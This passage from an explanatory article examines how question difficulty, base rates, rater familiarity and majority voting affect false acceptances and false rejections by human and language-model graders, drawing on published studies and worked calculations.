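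*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes separating these causes by dividing the error in a label into a part due to the item, a part due to the rater's stable tendencies, and a part that varies between labelling sessions. To estimate these parts, researchers would need several raters to grade the same answers and each rater to grade many answers, preferably in more than one session.

### The base-rate trap

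Hard questions usually get fewer correct answers, so rater error can appear linked to difficulty even if the raters behave the same way throughout. Suppose raters always reject 10% of correct answers and accept 30% of wrong ones. On easy questions 80% of the answers are correct, and on hard questions 30% are.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances as a share of all marks | 6% | 21% |
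| Wrong rejections as a share of all marks | 8% | 3% |
| Share of acceptances that are wrong | 8% | 44% |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 36% | 6% |

The false positive rate is 30% on both sets, and wrong acceptances are more common on the hard set only because it has more wrong answers to accept. If researchers counted errors as a share of all marks, they would find more than three times as many wrong acceptances on the hard set and less than half as many wrong rejections, and they might conclude that difficulty makes raters more likely to accept a wrong answer. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to count errors separately for correct and incorrect answers at each level of difficulty.

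Real base rates vary with difficulty, though often by less than in this example. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), school students got 53% of short-answer questions right, and a question's difficulty correlated modestly with whether the answer was correct.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) found a similar pattern in answers from AI systems. It tested eight assistants on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act, each labelled easy, medium or hard by annotators. An answer was correct only if it met every criterion listed for that question. The assistants failed 16.6% of the easy questions, 15.8% of the medium ones and 30.8% of the hard ones. If human raters accepted the usual 30% of wrong answers at every difficulty level, wrong acceptances would rise from 5% of all marks on easy questions to 9% on hard ones.

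### More to check

The hard questions in the EU AI Act results may have been hard because they had more criteria, an average of 3.7 compared with 1.8 for easy questions. The correlation between difficulty and correctness was modest but statistically significant (ρ = −0.24, p = 0.006). It was no longer significant after Virgolin and colleagues controlled for the number of criteria (p = 0.33).

The failure rates for individual criteria support this explanation. The assistants missed about 13% of the criteria on easy questions, 8% on medium ones and 13% on hard ones, so criteria were no harder to meet on hard questions than on easy ones. But an answer with more criteria has more chances to fail. If each criterion had an independent 13% chance of failure, an answer would fail about 22% of the time with 1.8 criteria and 40% with 3.7. The actual rates were lower, probably because failures tend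 to occur in the same answers.

Difficulty may still have had an effect. There were only 18 hard questions, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Having to cover several points may also be part of what makes a question hard, in which case controlling for the number of criteria also controls for part of the difficulty. The annotators could see trial answers from language models while they prepared the questions, and this may have influenced which questions they called hard.

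In this study, a language model did the grading, and a person who reviewed 50 of its judgements agreed with all of them. The results therefore show how hard it was to give a correct answer and don't include error rates for human raters. Some failures may also reflect the annotators' preferences. For example, the question that assistants failed most often was whether a system counts as high-risk if it structures or deduplicates information for a use on one of the Act's lists. The criterion required a clear "no", so "not necessarily" did not pass.

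The number of criteria could still affect human raters' two errors differently. Suppose a rater checks an answer against each criterion separately and accepts it only if it passes every one. Suppose also that the rater wrongly fails 5% of the criteria an answer meets and wrongly passes 30% of those it doesn't, and that each incorrect answer misses exactly one criterion.

| | False negative rate | False positive rate |
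|---|---|---|
| Two points, rater checks both | 10% | 29% |
| Four points, rater checks all four | 19% | 26% |
| Four points, rater checks two at random | 10% | 59% |

A rater who checks all four points has twice as many chances to find an imaginary fault in a correct answer, so the false negative rate almost doubles. The false positive rate falls slightly because the rater sometimes rejects a wrong answer for the wrong reason. A rater who has time to check only two of the four points misses many real faults, and the false positive rate doubles instead. If hard questions have more points to check, thorough raters might reject more correct answers and hurried raters might accept more wrong ones.

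### Evidence from exam graders

Padó and Padó (2021), in *Determinants of grader agreement*, looked at difficulty and correctness together in six collections of students' short answers, each marked by two graders. They counted the graders as agreeing if their scores differed by less than half of the available points. Annotators classified the questions by the kind of thinking they required, such as recalling a fact or explaining a concept, but the study did not include perceived difficulty.

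The table gives the results of their statistical models for the easiest and hardest levels. The numbers are log-odds of agreement relative to incorrect answers at the easiest level, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7.

| Type of question and answer | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions, incorrect answers | 0.00 | 2.24 |
| Language questions, correct answers | 3.14 | 2.13 |
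| Content questions, incorrect answers | 0.00 | −1.17 |
| Content questions, correct answers | 1.13 | −0.89 |

On the easiest questions, the odds that graders agreed were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, by a factor of about 23 for language questions and 3 for content questions. Padó and Padó suggest that graders can match a correct answer against a reference, while wrong answers vary more and need more interpretation. On the hardest questions, which require more argument from students, the gap in agreement between correct and incorrect answers almost disappeared.

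If two graders agree on 80% of the incorrect answers to the easiest content questions, the model's estimates imply that they agree on about 93% of the correct ones. For the harder content questions, the estimates imply agreement on 55% of incorrect answers and 62% of correct ones. The overall drop in agreement was not statistically significant, but the narrowing of the gap between correct and incorrect answers was.

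If graders can only mark an answer correct or incorrect, then whenever two graders disagree, one has either wrongly rejected a correct answer or wrongly accepted an incorrect one. In the content example, disagreement rises from 7% to 38% on correct answers and from 20% to 45% on incorrect ones. This is consistent with a rise in both error rates, with a slightly larger rise in wrong rejections.

There are several reasons not to rely on that interpretation. The analysis misses any mistake that both graders make. Some collections gave partial credit, and the grades treated as correct were those supplied with each collection, which were also assigned by people. For language questions, difficulty was also hard to separate from the source of the answers. In two collections, more than 80% of the answers were to questions at the easiest level. The third had none at that level, and its trained graders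 were more consistent overall.

Padó and Padó are unsure whether their findings on difficulty apply generally. The reduced advantage for correct answers appeared in only three of the five collections where they could test for it. They had split one of their six collections into language and content parts, and could not test two of the resulting seven. They are more confident that long answers are harder to grade consistently. Harder questions may therefore cause disagreement partly because they call for longer answers, which take more effort to check.

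The base rate of correct answers also affects agreement. In the most consistently graded collection, which contains answers to questions from a US immigration quiz, graders agreed on 96% of the answers. According to the data notebook that Pado and Pado published with the analysis, 5,936 of the 6,979 answers were correct. Graders agree more readily about correct answers, so some of that consistency may come from the high base rate.

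### What people do when a question feels hard

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* recorded perceived difficulty, but its participants answered questions instead of grading answers. Each of the 459 participants got ten questions with passages, highlighted the answers they found, and rated the questions' difficulty from 1 to 5. The researchers then measured recall, the share of the official answer that the person had highlighted, and precision, the share of the highlighted words that belonged to the official answer.

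People tended to have higher recall on questions they rated as easier, but precision was generally better on questions they gave the highest difficulty rating. The researchers suggest that people become more selective when a question seems hard. If graders did the same, they would apply a stricter criterion to hard questions, rejecting more right answers and perhaps even accepting fewer wrong ones, as in the calculation with a c of +0.20.

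The pattern has other possible explanations. The researchers mention that hard questions may require more specific answers, or that people may concentrate more on them. In a sample of imperfect answers, people had mostly found the right place but highlighted too many words, so highlighting fewer would have raised precision without any better understanding of the passage. Precision also depends on the length of the official answer. If the questions that seemed hard had longer official answers, precision could be higher on them even if people highlighted the same number of words.

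The researchers show the pattern in a chart but don't report a statistical test of it. People also rated the difficulty of questions while working on them, so struggling to find the answer may have caused the high ratings. The result makes it plausible that graders apply a stricter criterion to hard questions, but it is weak evidence that they do.

### When a hard question feels easy

Perceived difficulty can make raters more careful only if they notice that a question is hard, and research on confidence suggests that they often underestimate the difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. For example, average confidence might fall from 85% on easy questions to 75% on hard ones, while accuracy falls from 90% to 55%.

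Koriat (2008) gives a possible explanation for the worst cases. People were more confident in their correct answers on questions that most people got right, but more confident in their wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat argues that people cannot directly tell whether an answer is true. They seem to rely on cues such as how quickly it comes to mind, and the popular answer comes quickly whether or not it is correct.

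This also means that researchers can produce overconfidence through their choice of questions. Questions chosen because people get them wrong will probably include many popular misconceptions, and people will look more overconfident on them than on a representative set. Koriat makes the related point that confidence will be accurate only if most of people's answers to the sampled questions are correct.

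A false belief can cause both errors, even on a question that feels easy. If 70% of raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, 70% will fail a question about it, but most of them would probably call the question easy. Questions like this would weaken the correlation between error rates and perceived difficulty, or even reverse it if there were enough of them.

Overconfidence can have a different effect on raters who have no answer of their own. They can't reject an answer for conflicting with what they believe, so their judgment depends on how much they trust it. Longer explanations raised this trust in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, so these raters may accept a wrong answer to a hard question if it comes with a long explanation.

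### When the grader could not have answered

Asking whether a grader could have answered the question avoids some of the problems with perceived difficulty. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) did this with language models as graders in *No Free Labels*. Six models answered 200 questions, mostly about business and finance, and analysts with finance-related degrees marked the answers with the help of correct references. Five of the models then graded the same answers. Because each grader had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions it had got right from those it had got wrong.

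The table gives agreement with the analysts for four of the model graders, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model grader | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
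| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Without a reference, three of the four models agreed much less with the analysts on questions the models could not answer than on questions they could. Yi's agreement did not drop as much, but it was poor on both kinds of question.

The base rate may account for some of the difference. GPT-4o's overall score without a reference was 0.48, higher than its scores of 0.46 and 0.21 on the two groups of questions. An overall percentage of agreement would lie between the two group scores, so the score must also depend on the mix of verdicts, as Cohen's kappa does. Kappa between the example rater (10% false negatives, 30% false positives) and the gold label is 0.60 when half of the answers are correct but only 0.42 when a fifth are. So a grader could score lower on hard questions because more of the answers to them are wrong.

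The comparison with and without a reference is more convincing because the answers are the same both times. A human-written reference raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.21 to 0.67 on the questions it could not answer, but only from 0.46 to 0.59 on those it could. When GPT-4o wrote the reference itself, agreement on the questions it could not answer rose only to 0.24, presumably because the reference was usually wrong. This is good evidence that not knowing the answer was a large part of the problem.

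Krumdick and colleagues report agreement here, so we can't tell whether the models accepted more wrong answers or rejected more right ones.

Like language models, people probably grade worse when they don't know the answer, but they may have trouble with different questions. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that language models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people's success rate hardly changed, though the human results came from a buzzer quiz and the conditions were not identical. A question that is hard for a model grader may therefore be easy for a person, and people may most need a reference on questions that the model could grade without one.

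## Do familiarity and interest make raters more accurate?

People who know a subject should wrongly accept and wrongly reject fewer answers. Few studies test what their raters know, though. Most use raters' own ratings of their familiarity with the subject, which are only loosely related to knowledge. Interest may affect how hard raters work, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to judge whether an answer is correct.

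As with perceived difficulty, no study seems to compare ratings of familiarity and interest with the rates of both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

### How well people rate their own knowledge

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades and similar measures. The correlation averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.63 across the meta-analyses. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* reports a similar correlation, 0.32. People seem to judge their language skills more accurately. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found a correlation of 0.466 across 67 studies. The correlation varied with the criteria people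 had for rating themselves and whether they had training.

A correlation of 0.29 is weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two people chosen at random, the one with the higher self-rating will have more ability about 59% of the time. With a correlation of 0.466, the figure is about 65%.

These figures are mostly about broad abilities, and raters may be more accurate about a single topic. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think*, Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings were more accurate when the measure of performance was specific and objective, and when people had more experience with the task.

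In *Are Self-Assessments Reliable Indicators of Topic Knowledge?* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2010), forty students and postdoctoral researchers, mostly in the life sciences, rated their knowledge of 409 terms from a medical thesaurus and then their familiarity with several genomics topics. The researchers scored each person's knowledge of a topic from their ratings of the terms that indexed its relevant documents. People with higher scores tended to report more familiarity, but the relationship was weak and individuals varied a great deal. The scores also came from self-ratings, so someone who overrated their knowledge of the terms could have overrated their familiarity with the topic as well. The study therefore shows that people's self-ratings are somewhat consistent with each other, but it doesn't test whether they are accurate.

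Even that consistency can depend on the wording of the question. *Relevance behaviour in TREC* (Ruthven, 2014) analysed two questionnaires in which the same assessors rated their specific knowledge of a search topic and their familiarity with it, and found a correlation of only 0.092 between the two ratings. A study's conclusion could therefore depend on which question is used.

Inaccurate self-ratings can also hide a real effect of knowledge. Suppose knowledge correlates with grading accuracy at 0.5, and self-ratings correlate with knowledge at 0.29 and are related to accuracy only through knowledge. The correlation between self-ratings and accuracy would then be 0.5 × 0.29, or about 0.15. A study would need about 370 raters for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, but only about 30 if it measured knowledge directly. So knowledge may still matter even when a small study finds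 no effect of self-rated familiarity.

### Physicians and students judging the same labels

Training is a more objective sign of expertise than a self-rating. In *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026) asked two physicians and two medical students to check a dataset about battlefield first aid. Each item had one or more video frames and a label for the intervention they showed, such as a tourniquet or wound packing. A model that processes images and text had assigned the labels, and the dataset included only labels that at least three of six models endorsed.

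The raters marked each label correct, unclear or wrong. They also judged up to three answers per item as correct, correct with a minor problem, or incorrect. These answers quoted medical guidance. The table shows how often each rater chose "correct" on the 88 rated items that stayed in the dataset. Physician 2 had training in this kind of casualty care.

| What they judged | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Student 1 | Student 2 |
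|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the intervention | 69% | 69% | 93% | 94% |
| Answer about doctrine | 74% | 91% | 95% | 76% |
| Answer about clinical reasoning | 59% | 92% | 92% | 60% |
| Answer about procedure | 68% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

The students were more lenient about the labels than the physicians, accepting 23 of the 30 that at least one physician had questioned. But we can't tell whether they were too lenient, because nobody independently established which labels were right.

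If the 69% of labels that a physician accepted were exactly the correct ones, each student must have accepted at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. If all the labels were correct, the students made few errors and each physician failed to accept 31% of the correct labels. The truth is probably between these two cases, but the acceptance rates don't show where.

The physicians also called labels unclear (20% and 23%) more often than wrong (10% and 8%). The students called 3% and 5% wrong. If we count "unclear" as an acceptance, the gap in acceptance between physicians and students shrinks from about 25 percentage points to about 5. Much of the difference therefore comes from how sure each group had to be before choosing "correct".

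There is some reason to take the physicians' doubts seriously. Each questioned about 27 labels, and they questioned only 30 different labels between them, so they must have doubted mostly the same ones. Both accepted the label in 82% of the scenes where the intervention was clearly visible, but only 44% where it was partly visible. They were often unsure when two devices looked alike or when a frame could show either of two steps in a procedure. A student who didn't know about the second device or step would have had less reason to hesitate.

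Five other models gave the dataset's label 79% of the time when both physicians had accepted it and 65% of the time when both had questioned it. This difference doesn't show whether the questioned labels were wrong or the scenes were hard to make out, since either could cause a model to miss the label. Kim and colleagues treat the physicians' ratings as a sign of difficulty and did not use them to change the labels.

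For the quoted answers, the biggest differences were between raters in the same group. The physician with casualty-care training gave ratings much closer to Student 1's than to the other physician's. Most of these differences came from how readily each rater recorded a minor problem, and no rater called more than 11% of any type of answer incorrect. Each group had only two people, all co-authors of the study, so personal habits could easily be mistaken for effects of expertise.

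### What experts look for in a long answer

Experts may also check different things. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields to choose the better of two long answers and explain why. The researchers compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 by crowd workers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using web pages.

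The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowd workers in 20. Experts chose an answer for its completeness 12 times and crowd workers 6 times. The crowd workers were more likely to choose an answer for being concise or specific, which anyone can judge without knowing the subject. One expert noticed a false claim in an answer about blood clots, that blood thinners break clots down. A crowd worker might have caught this error by using a source document, but only if they thought to check that sentence.

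This compares what people mentioned, so it doesn't show that the experts' verdicts were more accurate. The experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. The two groups also judged different questions, with answers from different models. The experts often disagreed with one another, with agreement ranging from a kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Their task was to choose the better answer, so they may have valued different qualities.

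Both groups, experts included, most often decided by how easy an answer was to understand. This is reasonable when the aim is to find the most helpful answer, but it could mislead a rater who is supposed to judge correctness.

Caring about completeness could also affect both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. An expert who cares about it may notice that an answer leaves out an essential condition, but may also reject a correct answer for being too short. In one comparison about baldness, the expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes over one that gave a single theory. An extra cause makes an answer look more complete even if that cause is false.

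### What relevance assessors mark when they know the topic

Familiarity and interest have received more attention in studies of relevance assessment, where people decide whether a document helps with a search. Relevance differs from correctness because a document full of errors can still be relevant, and the person who needs the information has the final say on whether it helps. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who asked the question. These studies therefore can't provide error rates for graders, but they can show whether people who report more knowledge or interest accept more documents, work harder or feel surer of their judgments. Graders might behave similarly.

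Ruthven, Baillie and Elsweiler (2007), in *The relative effects of knowledge, interest and confidence in assessing relevance*, gave a questionnaire to assessors in TREC's HARD track, which tested whether information about searchers could improve search results. Assessors' knowledge, interest and confidence were each related to how many documents they marked relevant, and to how many of those they marked highly rather than marginally relevant. According to Ruthven's later paper, assessors who knew more about a topic tended to mark more documents relevant and to call more of them highly relevant.

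In that paper, Ruthven used the 2005 data to find the combination of self-ratings that best matched a combination of outcomes, such as the share of documents marked relevant. The squared correlation between the two combinations was 0.525. Specific knowledge was most closely linked to the combined self-rating (0.755), followed by interest (0.668) and familiarity (0.456), while confidence had almost no link (0.105). Assessors marked a larger share of the documents relevant on topics where they reported more knowledge and interest.

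The result for familiarity is hard to interpret. Familiar topics got more "relevant" marks, but when familiarity is combined with knowledge and interest, its weight has the opposite sign. That would normally mean that familiar topics got fewer "relevant" marks once the other two ratings were taken into account. However, the correlations Ruthven reports between familiarity and the other ratings are too small to produce this reversal, so one of the published figures may be a misprint.

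The effects of the topics are also hard to separate from those of the assessors. In *Examining Assessor Attributes at HARD 2005* (Baillie and Ruthven, 2006), six assessors covered all 50 topics. They rated their familiarity as high for only four topics, but their interest as high for 30. Two of the six marked more documents relevant, on average, than the others. If those two also tended to give high self-ratings, their personal habits could account for part of the relationship.

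If assessors who know a topic do mark more documents relevant, they may be too generous, or they may see relevance that other people miss. An assessor who knows what a Hoya is can tell that an article about one supports the answer "Georgetown". Without independent verdicts on the documents, we can't tell whether the extra relevant marks make their judgments more or less accurate.

### People who needed the information

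*A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues, 2016) compared how people judged documents for their own searches and for other people's. Twenty participants, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, each described two real searches. They then judged 15 documents for each of six searches, two of their own and four of other people's, which gave 1,800 judgements.

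Participants knew far more about their own topics than about other people's (an average of 5.3 compared with 2.1 on a seven-point scale) and were more interested in them (5.5 compared with 3.5). When judging documents on other people's topics, they still agreed with the person who needed the information on 79% of documents. Agreement was higher for searches with a single definite answer (84%) than for open-ended ones (75%). Grading correctness is probably more like the searches with a definite answer, because it leaves less room for personal preferences.

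The study found no sign that more familiar or interested outsiders agreed more with the person who needed the information. People marked about 45% of documents relevant both for their own searches and for other people's, although the documents were not all the same. This doesn't fit the idea that familiarity makes people accept more.

But it is not strong evidence that knowledge has no effect. Outsiders most often rated their knowledge 1, the lowest possible score, so there were few well-informed outsiders to compare with the rest. Much of the disagreement also seems to have been about what the owner of the search wanted, which knowledge of the subject would not reveal. Five outsiders judged each document, and their majority judgment matched the owner's no more often than a single outsider's did. This suggests that the outsiders sometimes shared an interpretation that the owner did not.

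Interest did seem to affect effort. In interviews, participants said they were more willing to spend time reading documents for their own searches. One participant who was bored by a topic said "it was hard to care whether a document was relevant or not". But participants needed less time per word on their own searches, presumably because they knew what to look for. The time a rater spends is therefore a poor measure of interest unless we also know how familiar they are with the subject.

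People were also more confident about their own searches, with an average of 6.3 out of 7 compared with 5.7. Wakeling and colleagues found that over half of the participants used the confidence scale partly to record how relevant a document was. Graders might do the same, reporting high confidence for a good answer and low confidence for a poor one, even when they are sure it is wrong.

Other studies of relevance judgements have found conflicting effects of expertise. Bailey, Soboroff and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared people who had written the search topics, task experts who had not written them, and non-experts who had not written them either. Wakeling and colleagues cite this as one of three studies that linked topic knowledge to better judgements, but they also cite a study from TREC's legal track in which people without legal expertise judged documents better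 than the experts did.

### How familiarity and interest could change each error

Real knowledge of a subject should help a rater tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A feeling of familiarity might instead make the rater more lenient. Someone who has often heard the terms in an answer may find it easy to follow and accept it, without being any better at spotting its errors. Interest in the subject could make the rater check more carefully.

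The table shows how these changes could affect the rater who starts with a d′ of 1.81 and a criterion c of −0.38. The numbers are invented, but the error rates follow from the formulas in the previous section.

| Change | d′ | c | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | −0.38 | 10% | 30% |
| More knowledge | 2.40 | −0.38 | 6% | 21% |
| A feeling of familiarity | 1.81 | −0.68 | 6% | 41% |
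| More careful checking | 2.40 | −0.10 | 10% | 14% |

Knowledge and the feeling of familiarity both reduce wrong rejections of correct answers to 6%. On incorrect answers, knowledge reduces wrong acceptances, while familiarity increases them. A test set of mostly correct answers would therefore make familiarity seem helpful, and one of mostly incorrect answers would make it seem harmful.

In this example, careful checking halves the false positive rate but doesn't reduce false negatives. The rater finds more real errors but also becomes harder to convince. For correct answers, the better discrimination lowers the false negative rate and the stricter criterion raises it by the same amount. Interest might not have this effect in practice, because an interested rater could spend the extra time reading around the subject, or could become more lenient because they hope an appealing answer is true.

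The existing evidence doesn't favour any one of these patterns. The TREC assessors accepted more when they reported more knowledge, while the casualty-care physicians accepted fewer labels than students with less training. Both findings can be true, because one concerns self-rated knowledge and the other concerns training. However, neither study can separate leniency from discrimination.

### Why a simple comparison would mislead

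If raters choose which questions to judge, fewer errors on subjects they find interesting could be an effect of knowledge rather than interest. On a forum, for example, people tend to read and judge answers on subjects they like, and they probably know more about those subjects too. In Ruthven's data, interest and familiarity had a correlation of 0.467.

Familiar questions also tend to seem easier. In Cole and colleagues' study, people with higher knowledge scores generally found the search tasks less difficult afterwards. If graders make fewer errors on familiar questions, the reason could be that those questions are easier for everyone, and a comparison that ignores this would overstate the effect of familiarity. The base-rate trap applies here too, because easy questions tend to get more correct answers.

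The order of questions on a form also matters. Participants in Wakeling and colleagues' study rated their interest in a topic only after judging all 15 documents. Judging a frustrating set could have lowered that rating. Similarly, a rater who has just struggled with an answer may report less familiarity than they would have beforehand.

### A regression that would separate the effects

To avoid these problems, a study could assign questions to raters at random and have several raters grade each answer. Every question should come with both correct and incorrect answers, and the gold labels should come from someone other than the raters. Before seeing an answer, each rater would report familiarity, interest and perceived difficulty. They would also take a short quiz on the subject that doesn't give away the answer.

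The researchers could then fit this model once to the correct answers and once to the incorrect ones:

z(probability of accepting) = a + b₁ × familiarity + b₂ × interest + b₃ × quiz score + b₄ × perceived difficulty + rater effect + question effect

Here z is the same function as in the formula for d′. The rater effect accounts for some people accepting more answers than others, whether or not the answers are correct. The question effect accounts for some questions having answers that tend to convince everyone or no one. The QED study found that some wrong answers are much more convincing than others, so the model also needs an answer effect if there are several answers of each kind per question.

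The b₁ from the correct answers shows how familiarity changes the acceptance of right answers, and the b₁ from the incorrect answers shows how it changes the acceptance of wrong ones. The definitions of d′ and c then give its effect on each:

change in d′ per point of familiarity = b₁(correct) − b₁(incorrect)

change in c per point of familiarity = −½ × [b₁(correct) + b₁(incorrect)]

If b₁ is 0.15 in both fits, two extra points of familiarity leave d′ unchanged and lower c by 0.30, which moves the example rater from the first row of the table to the third. If b₁ is 0.15 for correct answers and −0.15 for incorrect ones, two extra points raise d′ by 0.60 and leave c unchanged, the pattern we would expect from knowledge. The same calculation works for interest and the quiz score. Because the same raters appear in both fits, the researchers would need to estimate the uncertainty of these differences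 jointly, for example by repeating both fits on many random resamples of the raters.

It would help to split each self-rating into the rater's average and the difference from that average on a particular question. The average partly reflects how the person uses the scale, since one rater's 5 may be another's 3. We can use the difference to see whether a rater grades better on subjects they find more familiar or interesting than usual, which is closer to what we want to know.

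The model should include perceived difficulty if familiar questions are simply easier. But including it would remove part of the effect of familiarity if familiarity makes a question *feel* easy and the rater then takes less care. The researchers should fit the model with and without perceived difficulty and report both results. They could test the effort explanation similarly, by adding the time each rater spent and the number of sources they opened. If interest reduces wrong acceptances by making raters check more carefully, its coefficient for incorrect answers should move towards zero when the model includes these measures.

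The quiz will measure knowledge imperfectly, and badly if it has only five questions. Some of the effect of the unmeasured knowledge would then appear to be an effect of familiarity, so familiarity might seem to improve discrimination even if the feeling itself does nothing. A clear rise in the acceptance of wrong answers would be easier to interpret, because extra knowledge should normally reduce it.

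## When can a majority vote of raters be trusted?

Many evaluations have several raters mark each answer and keep the majority-vote label, the verdict most raters gave. Voting removes mistakes that only a minority of raters make, but a mistake that most of them make becomes the final label. Raters can be good at recognising correct answers and bad at catching wrong ones, so voting can reduce wrong rejections while increasing wrong acceptances.

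### What a vote does to each error

Suppose three raters grade an answer independently, and each has a probability e of giving the wrong verdict. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

majority error rate = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

e is the false negative rate for correct answers and the false positive rate for wrong ones. The example rater from earlier sections rejects 10% of correct answers, and a vote of three such raters rejects 2.8%. The same rater accepts 30% of wrong answers, and the vote accepts 21.6%. But if each rater accepts 60% of wrong answers, the vote accepts 64.8%.

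| Error rate of one rater | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, as a group of independent voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if each is more likely to be wrong.

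For graders, the condition has to hold separately for correct and incorrect answers, and overall accuracy can hide a failure on one of them. Raters who reject 10% of correct answers and accept 60% of wrong ones are right 75% of the time if 70% of the answers are correct. A majority of five such raters is right 78.9% of the time, but adding more raters lowers accuracy toward 70%. A very large panel would accept every answer, so every system would score 100%.

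The QED raters who saw no explanation were in roughly this position. If their error rates applied equally to every answer, a majority vote of three raters would cut wrong rejections from 9.6% to 2.6% and raise wrong acceptances from about 55% to about 57%.

Even when raters are right more often than not, a reliable majority may require many votes. According to *Reducing Crowdsourcing to Graphon Estimation, Statistically* (2017), the number of votes needed per item grows with 1/(2a − 1)², where a is the raters' average accuracy. Raters who catch 55% of wrong answers would therefore need about 16 times as many votes as raters who catch 70%.

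A panel can accept an answer only when all three raters do, instead of using a simple majority. This reduces a false positive rate of 60% to 21.6%, and one of 30% to 2.7%. But the panel then rejects 27.1% of correct answers, because one rater's mistake is enough to reject a correct answer. Requiring unanimity has much the same effect as giving a single rater a stricter criterion.

### When raters share their mistakes

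These figures all assume that raters err independently, but the QED raters tended to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose the average false positive rate is still 30%, but a quarter of the wrong answers fool 90% of raters and the rest fool only 10%. A vote of three then accepts 97.2% of the first kind and 2.8% of the second, or 26.4% overall, compared with 21.6% if every wrong answer were equally convincing. A vote of nine accepts 25%, compared with 9.9%, and adding more raters hardly lowers the 25%.

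The raters in this example never talk to each other, but they make the same mistakes because the same answers mislead them, perhaps through a popular misconception of the kind Koriat studied.

We can measure how much two raters' mistakes overlap by scoring each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then computing the correlation, ρ, between their scores. A ρ of 0 means that one rater's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and a ρ of 1 means that both raters make mistakes on exactly the same answers. Among the wrong answers in the example, ρ is about 0.57.

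Shared mistakes make extra votes less informative. If v is the variance of one vote, the average of n independent votes has a variance of v/n. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger, v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to v divided by an "effective" number of votes gives:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five raters with ρ = 0.4 therefore count as 5/2.6, or about 1.9 independent raters. Even a very large panel with that correlation would count as only about 1/ρ, or 2.5.

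The effective number measures how much random error a panel can average out, but not whether the majority will be right. Ten independent raters who each accept 60% of wrong answers count as ten full votes, but their majority will usually accept a wrong answer.

It is also better to calculate ρ separately for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose half the answers are correct, and raters independently reject 10% of the correct ones and accept 60% of the wrong ones. ρ across all the answers is then 0.27, because every rater makes more mistakes on the wrong answers. The raters may appear to share specific misconceptions when they are only lenient.

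### Nine AI judges that count as two

The same problem affects panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two datasets, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. One hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label was treated as correct.

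On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On the other two datasets, the best model was right more often than the majority (84.2% compared with 77.7%, and 91.2% compared with 88.7%).

If the nine models had erred independently, a panel with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli checked whether this was because some items were hard for everyone. Differences in how much people disagreed about each item explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely.

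Models from different developers were only slightly more independent than models from the same developer, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their mistakes to 0.456. Their mistakes were also correlated (0.44) on a fourth dataset, where they chose the better of two responses and the gold labels did not depend on a vote of 100 people.

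People seem to be more independent than models. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But this comparison favours people, because the gold label was their own majority answer. If most people misread an item the same way, they counted as right and any model that read it correctly counted as wrong. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from the 100, without tracking which person gave which label. The human figures therefore don't measure how independent three or five particular raters would be when they grade a convincing wrong answer.

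### Voting on answers and voting on verdicts

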